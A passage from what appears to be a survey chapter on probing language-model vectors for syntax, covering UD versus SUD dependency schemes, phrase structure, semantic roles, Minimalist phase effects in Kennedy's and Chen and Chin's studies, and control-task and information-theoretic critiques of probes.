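| Hindi | 22% | 4.3 | 7.4 | UD |
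| Chinese | 5% | 4.3 | 6.6 | UD |
| Hebrew | 14% | 5.1 | 7.3 | UD |
| Italian | 14% | 4.2 | 6.3 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.4 | 4.2 | Neither clearly |
| Basque | 2% | 3.5 | 4.2 | SUD |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 | Neither clearly |
| Korean | 2% | 3.9 | 4.1 | Neither clearly |

BERT's trees for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish fit SUD better than UD, mainly in the first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, where the trees are clearest, SUD's advantage was small in Basque and Turkish and almost disappeared in Finnish. The Turkish figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper counts Turkish among these exceptions but reports a BERT score of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD.

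These three languages use word endings for much of what English expresses with function words, so the two schemes produce similar trees for them. This leaves less room for a model to fit one scheme better than the other. In the Korean treebank, annotators often treated a content word and its function words as one unit, which also reduces the difference.

### A preference of the model or of the probe

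Across the 13 languages, UD's lead correlated at 0.82 with how much taller the SUD trees were than the UD trees. Within languages too, the probe generally recovered UD trees better than SUD trees for sentences whose SUD trees were much taller. The effects of height and function words are hard to separate, because every preposition that becomes a head adds a level to its branch. Chinese is the most informative case. It has few prepositions, but its SUD trees are much taller and UD has a clear lead, which suggests that height itself matters.

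SUD trees could be harder to predict from any representation. To check this, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes, adjusting BERT's weights along with the parsers'.

| Score of the full parsers | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| UAS | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| LAS | 86.5 | 86.8 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. SUD trees are therefore about as learnable as UD trees, and errors in converting the treebanks can't have done much harm. But a full parser can rearrange the vectors and combine them in non-linear ways, so we can't tell from its scores whether the structural probe is biased toward one scheme.

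The probe may favour flat trees, because its loss adds up the errors for all pairs of words, and taller trees contain larger distances. "Cat" and the last "the" are three arcs apart in the UD tree and four in the SUD tree. If errors grow with distance, distant pairs make up more of the loss in a tall tree, and training does less to get neighbours in the tree right, which is what UAS depends on. UD's lead of 3 or 4 points is also small compared with the 11.1 points that Hall Maudslay and colleagues gained in English by changing only the loss.

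A tree's height is not a geometrical obstacle in itself, because Coenen and colleagues' theorem applies to every tree. Any bias would have to come from training or from how the probe handles imperfect vectors.

One result suggests that UD's lead is not purely a bias of the probe. UD had no average lead in BERT's lowest layers, although the trees there were just as flat. This is weak evidence, since the probe recovers trees poorly from those layers anyway, and a bias might not show up until scores are higher. The comparison also lacks an untrained network, which would show how far UD leads without any training.

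The scores for different kinds of words are stronger evidence. In "chased the cat from the room", the phrase "from the room" could describe either the chasing or the cat. Under SUD, this choice determines the head of "from", and "room" attaches to "from". Under UD, it determines the head of "room", and "from" attaches to "room". UD scored better than SUD on prepositions and no worse on nouns. If it had only moved the difficulty from the preposition to the noun, it should have lost on nouns what it gained on prepositions. The vectors of nouns may contain more information about what a phrase modifies than the vectors of prepositions do, which would be a real property of the networks.

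The safest interpretation is that the structural probe recovers UD trees more easily from BERT and ELMo in languages with many function words. Part of this difference probably comes from the vectors, but the study can't show how much. Training a small parser on the same frozen vectors would be a good way to test this, because the parser's loss doesn't reward correct distances between distant words.

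There is less evidence from newer models. Vigneaux and colleagues probed models as large as GPT-J-6B, but only with Stanford trees. Probing has also become less common. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Some recent work has moved from comparing dependency schemes to Minimalist analyses, which contain structure that neither UD nor SUD records.

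### Dependencies against phrases

UD and SUD are similar, so one might expect a clearer result from comparing dependency trees with phrase-structure trees. Some researchers have suggested that BERT's training should favour phrases. Filling in the missing word in "the ___ mice" requires recognising that an adjective would complete a noun phrase, whereas the dependency arcs are less obvious from the task.

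*Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* tested this with 13 dependency treebanks and 10 phrase-structure treebanks. It turned both kinds of tree into one label per word, so the same linear classifier could predict either. For a dependency tree, the label can give the distance to the word's head. "Cats" in the running sentence would get "+3, nsubj", because its head "chase" is three words to the right. For a phrase-structure tree, the labels are like those of Arps and colleagues' probe.

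The raw scores can't be compared directly because LAS counts words and F1 counts phrases. The researchers therefore measured what share of the errors made with a randomly weighted network disappear with the trained one. Only Basque and Chinese appear in both sets of treebanks. The percentages below follow from the published scores for these two languages, with multilingual BERT and with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

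| Errors removed | Basque, dependencies | Basque, phrases | Chinese, dependencies | Chinese, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 34% | 36% | 35% | 48% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 29% | 20% | 16% | 41% |

The results for Chinese favour phrase structure with both models, but those for Basque favour dependencies with one model and slightly favour phrase structure with the other. The two sets of treebanks also contain different sentences, and the Chinese phrase-structure treebank is ten times the size of the dependency treebank. For reasons like these, the researchers advise against comparing languages across the two kinds of tree. They found no clear evidence that the vectors encode either kind better.

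Their results also depend on how the trees are written as labels. They wrote the same dependency trees in three ways: with the position of the head, with brackets that mark where arcs begin and end, and with the steps of a parser that builds the tree from left to right. The average LAS with multilingual BERT was almost identical for all three, at 34 to 35. With random weights it ranged from 18 to 22, so the trained network's lead varied from 12 to 17 points, even though the trees and vectors were the same for each notation. Notation could easily cause a difference of a few points between two formalisms as well.

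Alzetta and colleagues removed one obstacle by collecting sentences annotated with both kinds of tree. Their collection, also called Parallel Trees, contains 87,376 sentences in ten languages. They kept only sentences that both source treebanks divide into words in the same way, so that any difference lies in the syntactic annotation.

They then tested BERT on four tasks. In each, a probe had to predict a property of a sentence from a single vector, with the property defined once by the sentence's dependency tree and once by its phrase-structure tree. Results varied with the language and the experimental setting, so neither kind of tree consistently fit BERT better. Because the tasks concern whole sentences, they don't measure how accurately either kind of tree could be rebuilt from the word vectors.

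Even for the same sentence, the two kinds of tree can differ for reasons that have little to do with dependencies or phrases. For an Italian sentence meaning "All the radars in the scenario continue to operate normally", Alzetta and colleagues count a depth of 3 in the dependency tree and 6 in the phrase-structure tree. The gap depends partly on each treebank's annotation conventions. AnCora's annotators divided Spanish noun phrases into many nested levels, while the French Treebank's annotators kept noun phrases shallow. Predicting depth would therefore be a different task for a probe in Spanish than in French, although the two languages have similar grammars.

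### Schemes for who did what to whom

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) asked in *A Matter of Framing* whether the choice of scheme also affects which layers a probe uses. They studied semantic roles, which describe what each participant does in an event. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John" have different subjects, but John is the giver in both. Researchers use several sets of labels for these roles. In "The cat bought a mouse", the cat has the numbered role Arg0 in PropBank, the general role Agent in VerbNet and the specific role Buyer in FrameNet.

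They had the same English sentences labeled in all three ways, and a smaller German set. Their linear probe predicted a participant's role from the multilingual BERT vectors of the participant and its verb. Each vector was a weighted average over the layers, with separate trained weights for the verb and the participant, so the weights show which layers the probe relies on.

| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
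|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

For the participant, the probe relied on roughly the same layers under all three schemes as it does for dependency relations. For the verb, it relied on those syntactic layers again with English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it relied more on lower layers, which contain more information about the identity of the word.

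The difference between the schemes comes from what each label requires. PropBank's annotators tried to number the participants of similar verbs the same way, and Arg0 is very often the subject, so a probe can predict many of the labels from syntax alone. To choose between Buyer and Seller, the probe has to distinguish "buy" from "sell". So the difference doesn't show that BERT uses any of the three sets of roles.

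In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the German PropBank labels, which came from a corpus with FrameNet annotation. The labels' numbers are consistent only within a group of related verbs, so the probe needs information about the verb's group to predict them. Someone unaware that annotators used the labels differently in the two languages might conclude that BERT processes German verbs differently.

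### When one tree can be converted into another

If a program can turn every UD tree into the corresponding SUD tree, then vectors with enough information to determine the UD tree also have enough to determine the SUD tree. The main change in "from the room" is to make "from" the head of "room" and attach "from" to "chased". The program needs the labels to recognise "from" as a preposition. A difference in probe scores between convertible schemes therefore reflects how easily a particular probe can read the information, rather than whether the vectors contain it.

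The difference can be slight, as a small calculation shows. If the squared distances match the UD tree exactly, the step from "chased" to "room" and the step from "room" to "from" are perpendicular and have length 1, so we can write them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map can turn them into (1, 1) and (0, −1).

| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| chased, room | 1 | 2 |
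| room, from | 1 | 1 |
| chased, from | 2 | 1 |

The map changes the distances from those of the UD tree to those of the SUD tree. If it leaves the other steps unchanged, the distances from these words to "cat" also match the SUD tree. For this phrase in this sentence, a linear probe could fit either scheme perfectly.

A real probe has to use one matrix for all sentences. It could change schemes in this way only if the steps from verbs to nouns with prepositions pointed in similar directions in every sentence, and in different directions from the steps to nouns without prepositions, such as "cat". The polar probe's results suggest that directions are somewhat consistent. If UD scores higher, its lead may therefore partly reflect how irregular these directions are.

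Converting between phrases and dependencies loses more information. To turn a phrase-structure tree into a dependency tree, a program picks the head word of each phrase and links it to the heads of the smaller phrases inside. In the running sentence, "chase" is the head of "chase the mice" and "mice" is the head of "the mice", which gives the arc chase → mice. The node for the verb phrase disappears. To restore it, a program needs another rule, such as that a verb combines with its object before its subject. That rule works only if the arcs have labels, and the structural probe doesn't provide any.

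The Penn Treebank's dependency trees were converted from phrase-structure trees, so a probe's success on them isn't evidence for dependency grammar over phrase-structure grammar. Most of the ten treebanks in Parallel Trees were also converted at some point. Six began as phrase-structure treebanks, three combined both kinds of information, and only the Italian one began with dependencies.

Linguists disagree about how different phrase-structure trees and dependency trees are. According to Alzetta and colleagues, many still regard them as two notations for much the same thing, although a one-to-one conversion isn't always possible. Kulmizev and Nivre point out that converters rely on rules of thumb and lose information, and conclude that the two representations are not strictly commensurable. For probing, the disagreement matters mostly where a conversion loses information. For example, unlabelled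 arcs alone don't determine a verb phrase, so recovering a verb phrase from the vectors shows more than recovering the arcs does.

### What researchers mean by "syntax"

Kulmizev and Nivre complain more broadly that studies of language models often leave the meaning of "syntax" unclear. They distinguish a sentence's abstract structure from its coding properties, the means by which a language expresses that structure. English marks the subject mainly by its position before the verb, while Finnish marks it with case endings. Both sentences about the dog and the cat have a subject, an object and a phrase for the place, but encode these differently.

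Confusing the two can lead to wrong conclusions. A model that chooses the right verb form in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has shown that it can handle agreement, one of several coding properties. A model that copes with scrambled word order hasn't necessarily ignored syntax, because in "chases the cats the dog", a reader can still tell from the singular verb that the dog is doing the chasing.

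The distinction also clarifies the choice between UD and SUD. A preposition is a coding property of English, and UD keeps it at the edge of the tree so that the rest resembles the Finnish tree, while SUD places it on the path between the verb and the noun. If the vectors fit UD better, that would suggest they reflect relations between content words more than how English marks them. The better fit would need to hold for other probes before one could attribute it to the model.

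Studies that fit a probe to a treebank escape part of this criticism because, as Kulmizev and Nivre accept, their design makes clear which aspect of syntax they examine. But Kulmizev and Nivre object that the conclusions are valid only if the chosen trees describe the structure correctly. Other things being equal, they prefer methods that assume no particular kind of tree, but they don't want researchers to give up treebanks, since some results are hard to obtain without them.

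They also warn that an average over many constructions can hide large differences between them. Graichen and colleagues' review, which sorts findings into 11 kinds of syntactic phenomena, supports this. On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which a model should score the grammatical version higher, median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. These results come from comparing the models' scores for each pair, so they don't depend on a choice between UD, SUD and phrase-structure trees.

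## Grammatical distinctions that dependency trees leave out

Two questions with different meanings can have the same dependency tree. A speaker who asks "Do you know who stole the Crown Jewels?" wants to find out whether the listener can identify the thief, while one who asks "Who do you know stole the Crown Jewels?" assumes that the listener can and wants the name. In both questions, "stole" depends on "know" and "who" depends on "stole". Kennedy (2025) uses this example in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* and wanted to know whether networks encode distinctions that dependency trees miss.

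Linguists in the generative tradition, which goes back to Chomsky's phrase-structure grammars, draw much larger trees that capture more of these distinctions. Training a probe on such trees is difficult because annotation is expensive, linguists disagree about the correct analyses, and many of the nodes aren't words. Kennedy therefore trained the structural probe on ordinary dependency distances, then applied it to pairs of constructions with the same dependency distances but different generative trees. If the probe's distances differ in the direction expected from the generative trees, Kennedy counts this as evidence that the vectors encode some of the richer structure.

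### Minimalist trees

Minimalism, which Chomsky launched in the early 1990s, is a major current form of generative syntax. In this theory, an operation called Merge builds sentences by joining two units at a time. For example, it joins "the" and "mice" to form "the mice", then joins that phrase with "chase" to form "chase the mice".

Merge can also reuse a unit that is already in the tree. In "What did he eat?", "what" first merges with "eat" as its object and then merges again at the front, leaving a silent copy in its original place. Other silent elements have no pronounced copy. In "They wanted to annoy him", many Minimalists give "annoy" a silent subject called PRO, which refers to the same people as "they".

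A verb's complement is the phrase it combines with, and complements of different verbs differ in size:

| Complement | Example | Largest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | I saw [him eat] | verb phrase |
| Infinitival | I expect [him to eat] | tense phrase (TP), which holds "to" |
| Finite | I think [he ate] | complementiser phrase (CP), which can hold "that" |

Some of these phrases are phases. *The syntax of wh-agreement in Yemeni Ibbi Arabic* (2026) explains that once a phase is complete, only its edge remains available to the rest of the derivation. In English, the phases are the CP and the vP, an outer layer of the verb phrase that introduces the subject. In "What did she think he ate?", "what" starts as the object of "ate", so it has to stop at the edge of each phase on its way to the front.

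### "Seemed to annoy" and "wanted to annoy"

Kennedy's first contrast is between "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The first sentence is an example of raising, in which "they" starts as the subject of "annoy" and moves up to become the subject of "seemed". The second is an example of control, in which "they" is the subject of "wanted" from the start and determines whom PRO, the unpronounced subject of "annoy", refers to. A standard test for telling the two kinds of verb apart is whether the verb can take "there" as its subject. "There seemed to be a mouse stuck in the house" is good English, but "There wanted to be a mouse stuck in the house" isn't.

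Many linguists assume that raising verbs take a TP and control verbs take a larger CP. If so, the words after "to" should be further from "they" in the control sentence, even though the two sentences have identical dependency trees. Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each type and tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, with the Qwen2.5 models having about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Kennedy used each model's best layer and excluded pairs of words that the probe had connected incorrectly, which left about 88% of the distances.

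| Pair of words | Tree distance | Probe, control | Probe, raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

When all models are analyzed together, the first three differences are statistically significant. The last pair serves as a check because the theory predicts no difference for it. When the models are analyzed separately, the distance to "annoy" differs significantly in seven of eight, but the distance to "to" does so in only two. This is unexpected because "to" is also inside the extra CP. Kennedy knows of no syntactic theory that would explain it and suspects that vectors for words with so little meaning encode structure differently.

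The contrast may also reflect meaning. In the control sentence, "they" refers to the people who want something, but in the raising sentence, "seem" gives "they" no role. Abeillé (2024), in *Control and raising*, writes that Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a rival framework, treats this difference as mainly semantic. Kennedy accepts that the additional role in the control sentence could produce the longer distances, and doesn't think syntax and meaning can be fully separated. The results show that the vectors distinguish raising from control, but they are weaker evidence for an extra CP.

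### Complement size in BERT

Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, tested complement size with questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, "what" is the object of the last verb, so the two words are one arc apart in a dependency tree. In Kennedy's Minimalist trees, the path between them has about 11, 13 and 15 steps, respectively.

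Kennedy ran 18,252 questions, some with two nested clauses, through Hewitt and Manning's published probe for layer 16 of BERT-large, and analysed only the 4,034 in which the probe linked "what" to the right verb. The share of questions kept ranged from 7% to 55%, depending on the construction and its length. This uneven selection could distort the comparison. Spanning trees tend to use short links, so questions with a large distance between "what" and the verb were the most likely to be excluded.

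Longer questions also had larger probe distances, so Kennedy's statistical model included the number of words between "what" and the verb. Its published coefficients give the following differences from the bare complement:

| Words in between | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| 7 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.26 |

Kennedy concludes that the distance grows with the size of the complement. The table supports this for finite complements, but the distance is greater for infinitival complements than for bare ones only in the longer questions. Kennedy also considers a simpler explanation, that BERT and the probe are sensitive to whether a clause is finite. This explanation fits the figures at least as well as a scale with three sizes.

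### Opposite effects in 13 newer models

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin tested 13 newer models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on the same three complements. They generated 1,000 sets of three questions, with the same embedded subject and verb within each set. They trained a probe for every layer on the UD English Web Treebank and applied it to the questions without further training.

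They measured two distances. The first is between "what" and the embedded subject, "him" or "he", which are two arcs apart in their intended trees. The second is between the embedded subject and its verb, "eat" or "ate", which are one arc apart. The effect of a complement on each distance is the average difference from the bare question. The distances in the bare questions are around 2 to 3, and most effects are between 0.1 and 0.5.

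In all 13 models, the distance from "what" to the subject was greater in finite questions, with median effects from 0.10 to 0.50. The infinitival effect was weaker and mostly positive in only ten models. As in Kennedy's BERT data, finite clauses stand out more clearly than clauses of intermediate size.

The main finding is that the subject and verb were closer together in finite clauses than in the bare question, and further apart in infinitival clauses. Both effects held in most layers of every model. Chen and Chin argue that no simple explanation predicts effects in opposite directions. Dependency distance is equal across the constructions, so it predicts no effect. Linear distance predicts only the infinitival effect, because "to" separates "him" from "eat" while "he" and "ate" are adjacent. If more structure between two words always meant a greater distance, the subject and verb couldn't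 be closer in finite clauses than in the bare question.

The three complements also follow different verbs, which could have caused the effects. Chen and Chin therefore compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was again greater in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But "expect" doesn't take a bare complement, so the baseline still had to use other verbs. Measured against that baseline, the finite effect was positive in four models, so the control didn't reproduce the opposite signs of the finite and infinitival effects in every model. Chen and Chin attribute this to "expect" being a less typical verb for finite complements.

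### Swapping the verb's vector

The finite and infinitival questions also differ in length, in verb form and in whether they contain "to". To control for these differences, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another input. They kept the words of a question such as "What did she expect him to eat?" unchanged but replaced the model's vector for "expect" with one for "think".

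If the probe tracks phases, this swap should increase the distance from "what" to "him" and reduce the distance from "him" to "eat". The reverse swap, which puts an infinitival verb's vector into a finite question, should have the opposite effects. That makes four predicted shifts per model. The table shows how many occurred and the median effects on the subject-verb distance in the earlier experiments.

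| Model | Finite | Infinitival | Finite, with "expect" | Predicted shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.16 | +0.15 | −0.08 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.15 | +0.24 | +0.03 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.21 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.02 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.16 | +0.21 | −0.17 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | +0.28 | +0.10 | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.16 | +0.31 | +0.03 | 4 of 4 |
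| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.01 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.17 | +0.22 | −0.07 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.18 | +0.23 | −0.11 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.18 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.19 | +0.10 | −0.23 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.29 | +0.08 | −0.30 | 4 of 4 |

All four shifts occurred in eight of the 13 models. They were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, while swaps between verbs of the same class, such as "think" and "believe", caused shifts of at most 0.17. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" to the subject changed the wrong way in both directions of the swap. In the other three exceptions, the finite verb's vector increased the distance between "him" and "eat" instead of reducing it. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for why these models differ.

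The patch didn't change "to", sentence length or verb agreement, so they can't have caused the shifts. Chen and Chin also argue that shifts in opposite directions require structure specific to each pair of words. However, all 13 models process text from left to right and "what" is the first word, so at any given layer its vector is the same in all 3,000 questions and the patch can't affect it. Both distances also involve the embedded subject. Suppose "what", the subject and the verb are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The subject's squared distances to "what" and the verb are then 1 and 4, and moving only the subject to 1.2 changes them to 1.44 and 3.24. A single change in how the model represents "him", for example as more like a subject and less like an object, could therefore produce both shifts.

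The experiment shows that the verb's vector influences later vectors, but not that the model's predictions depend on the structure the probe measures. Across 32 models, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found no clear link between the accuracy of syntactic probes and the models' success at choosing grammatical sentences.

### Are the dependency distances equal?

Chen and Chin assume that the embedded subject is one arc from its verb in all three questions. The Universal Dependencies (UD) guidelines contradict this for infinitives. The UD page on *xcomp* gives the example "We expect them to change their minds", in which "them" and "change" both depend on "expect", with "them" as its object. "Them" and "change" are therefore two arcs apart. For English, UD applies the same object label to any noun phrase that accompanies this type of clause. Kennedy's dependency trees also attach "him" to "see"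 in "see him eat".

| Pair of words | Trees | Bare | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| him/he, eat/ate | Chen and Chin's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| him/he, eat/ate | UD guidelines, with Kennedy's bare tree | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| what, him/he | Chen and Chin's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| what, him/he | UD guidelines, with Kennedy's bare tree | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Chen and Chin checked their distances with the spaCy parser and found the subject-verb distance constant in 98.8% of the sets. But spaCy uses an older, Stanford-style scheme. They say this scheme agrees with UD on the relevant arcs, but the guideline's example with "expect" contradicts that. They trained their probes on a UD treebank, so a probe that reproduced its training trees should put "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat".

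This would explain the negative finite effect, and the extra word "to" could explain the positive infinitival one. UD distance and linear distance together predict both signs, but neither does alone. The UD trees also predict the result with "expect". They may also explain the patch's effect on the subject-verb distance, because a noun after "think" is normally the subject of the next verb, while UD treats a noun after "expect" as an object.

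This explanation doesn't account for all the results. The finite effect is much smaller than a full arc, though that could be because the probe is imprecise. More seriously, "what" is closer to the subject in finite questions in the UD trees, but further away in the probes' output. Retraining the probes on trees that attach "him" to "eat" would show how much of the subject-verb result depends on the annotation.

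### Probe errors and word forms

Even if the gold distances were equal, a difference between probe distances could come from probe error rather than additional structure. Chen and Chin's probes missed about a third of the arcs or more, even at their best layers. Chen and Chin reply that they compare constructions with the same probe, so its overall accuracy doesn't determine the sign of an effect. But this answers the objection only if the probe made similar errors in all three constructions.

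There are reasons to doubt this. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes become less accurate with depth in the tree as well as with linear distance. Differences of 0.1 to 0.3 between constructions are also small compared with the differences between grammatical relations that Coenen and colleagues measured in BERT-large. Measuring many other sets of constructions for which neither theory predicts a difference would show how often effects of this size appear. Kennedy made a start on this with the check using "annoy" and "him".

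The probe doesn't change between questions, so any difference in its output must come from the vectors. But the vectors also encode word forms. "He" is usually a subject and "him" usually an object, so a probe could learn to place "he" near the verb that follows it without any information about phases. Chen and Chin show that the finite effect doesn't come from a few frequent combinations, since it was negative for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 models and for at least 18 in the other two, but this doesn't exclude a general effect of pronoun and verb forms. Three of their seven embedded subjects, such as "the student", have the same form in every question, so comparing these with the pronouns would be informative. The patch is the best evidence against an explanation based only on word forms. None of the three studies tested a network with random weights.

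### What phase theory predicts

Phase theory restricts which operations a grammar can perform. As Chen and Chin acknowledge, it does not predict anything about distances between vectors. They connect the two by assuming that words within the same completed phase have more similar vectors, which they call phase-internal cohesion. They point out that linguists treat phases as the domains for agreement and case, and that readers appear to integrate a clause's content at its end.

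In their analysis, a bare clause has no phase of its own. Infinitival and finite clauses both have a vP boundary between the subject and the verb, which should push the two words apart by some amount $a$. Only the finite clause has a CP that contains both words, which should pull them together by some amount $b$. The predicted effects are

$$\beta_{\text{inf}} = a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta_{\text{fin}} = a - b.$$

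The cohesion assumption predicts that the infinitival effect is positive and the finite effect is smaller. The finite effect is negative only if the CP outweighs the vP ($b > a$), which phase theory doesn't imply. Chen and Chin have no independent measure of $a$ or $b$. For Gemma-3-4B, the observed infinitival effect of +0.24 and finite effect of −0.15 give $a = 0.24$ and $b = 0.39$, but a finite effect of +0.10 would have fitted just as well, with $b = 0.14$. Chen and Chin call cohesion one possible account and regard the opposite signs as the stronger claim.

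The prediction for infinitival clauses also depends on how one analyses the other clauses. Kennedy treats the bare complement as a vP, which would give it the same boundary as the infinitival clause and remove the predicted difference between them. Chen and Chin classify three of their four infinitival verbs ("want", "allow" and "need") as verbs whose object is "him", with PRO as the subject of "eat". They state the cohesion account only for "expect", where "him" is the embedded subject. Yet the infinitival effect is positive in all 13 models for both types of verb, and similar in size. UD annotates both types alike. The difference between finite and infinitival clauses doesn't depend on the bare baseline, but it is also the difference one would expect from the UD guidelines.

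## What a successful probe shows about the vectors

A probe that recovers 80% of a treebank's arcs shows that one can predict much of the tree from the vectors. Researchers need more evidence to claim, as they often want to, that the vectors make the tree easy to predict, or that they encode grammar rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as word order or meaning. A large enough network could learn to predict trees from plain text, so a high score alone doesn't show that the vectors make the task easier. Even if they do, the reason may be that they encode which words are close together, since about half of the arcs in the Penn Treebank join neighbouring words.

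### Random answers as a test of the probe

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) replaces the correct answers with random ones. Each word gets the same random answer every time it occurs. No network could have learned these answers from text, so the probe has to memorise them.

The control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "cats" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The control task for dependency arcs randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. The table shows one possible outcome for part of the running example, "The cats in cities chase the mice".

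| Word | Real head | Random rule | Head in the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | chase | last word | mice |
| in | cities | itself | in |
| cities | cats | first word | The |
| mice | chase | first word | The |

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that finds 90% of the real heads and 60% of the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points. A larger probe that finds 93% and 91% has a selectivity of only 2 points, and its three extra points on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise.

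Hewitt and Liang compared simple probes with networks that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, using vectors from ELMo's first layer. The simple probe for parts of speech is linear, and the one for heads is bilinear, which means it scores each pair of words by multiplying both vectors with a single trained matrix.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
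|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the networks memorise far more random ones. On heads, the network with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. Making the hidden layer much smaller raised that network's selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to constrain networks by switching off random units during training, had little effect.

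Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% for random tags shows. But the structural probe did so poorly on Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees that memorisation can explain only a small part of its success.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy on real tags was 96.3 with Proj0 (the untrained LSTM layer), 97.2 with ELMo's first layer and 96.6 with its second. Accuracy with the second layer was barely higher than with Proj0, but the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for Proj0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity, which is enough to predict most tags, is easier to read from the other two layers. If so, the probe on the second layer depends more on what ELMo has learned about parts of speech.

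In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need baselines but object to using control tasks. The best possible solution to the tagging control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so a probe can score higher on selectivity by being bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes memorising its words. The random tags also remove ambiguity, because "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb.

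The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test had shown the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

Control tasks remain in use, but high selectivity shows only that the probe isn't simply memorising an answer for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate that the vectors encode the property, which goes too far for syntax. A rule that links every word to the next would find many real arcs and very few of the control task's random ones, so it would be selective without any grammar.

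### Why vectors can't contain more than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that, in one sense, looking for syntax in word vectors is pointless because the answer is known in advance. Their argument has three premises:

1. Probing estimates how much information the vectors carry about a linguistic property.
2. The network computes the vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't carry more information about the property than the sentence does.
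3. Different sentences produce different vectors, so one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. The vectors therefore can't carry less information either.

It follows that the vectors carry exactly as much information about the property as the plain text. "Information" here means mutual information,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the vectors and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If "chase" is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the vectors settle the question, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit.

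The second premise follows from the data-processing inequality. The third is a mild assumption, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector by coincidence. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of numbers stored on computers. They state the argument for parts of speech and arc labels, but it applies to any property, including whole trees.

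The first premise is the doubtful one. The same argument implies that a network with random weights also preserves all the information about the tree, as long as it gives different sentences different vectors. But the structural probe recovers far fewer arcs from Proj0, which has random weights, than from ELMo's first layer, so UUAS can't be a measure of mutual information.

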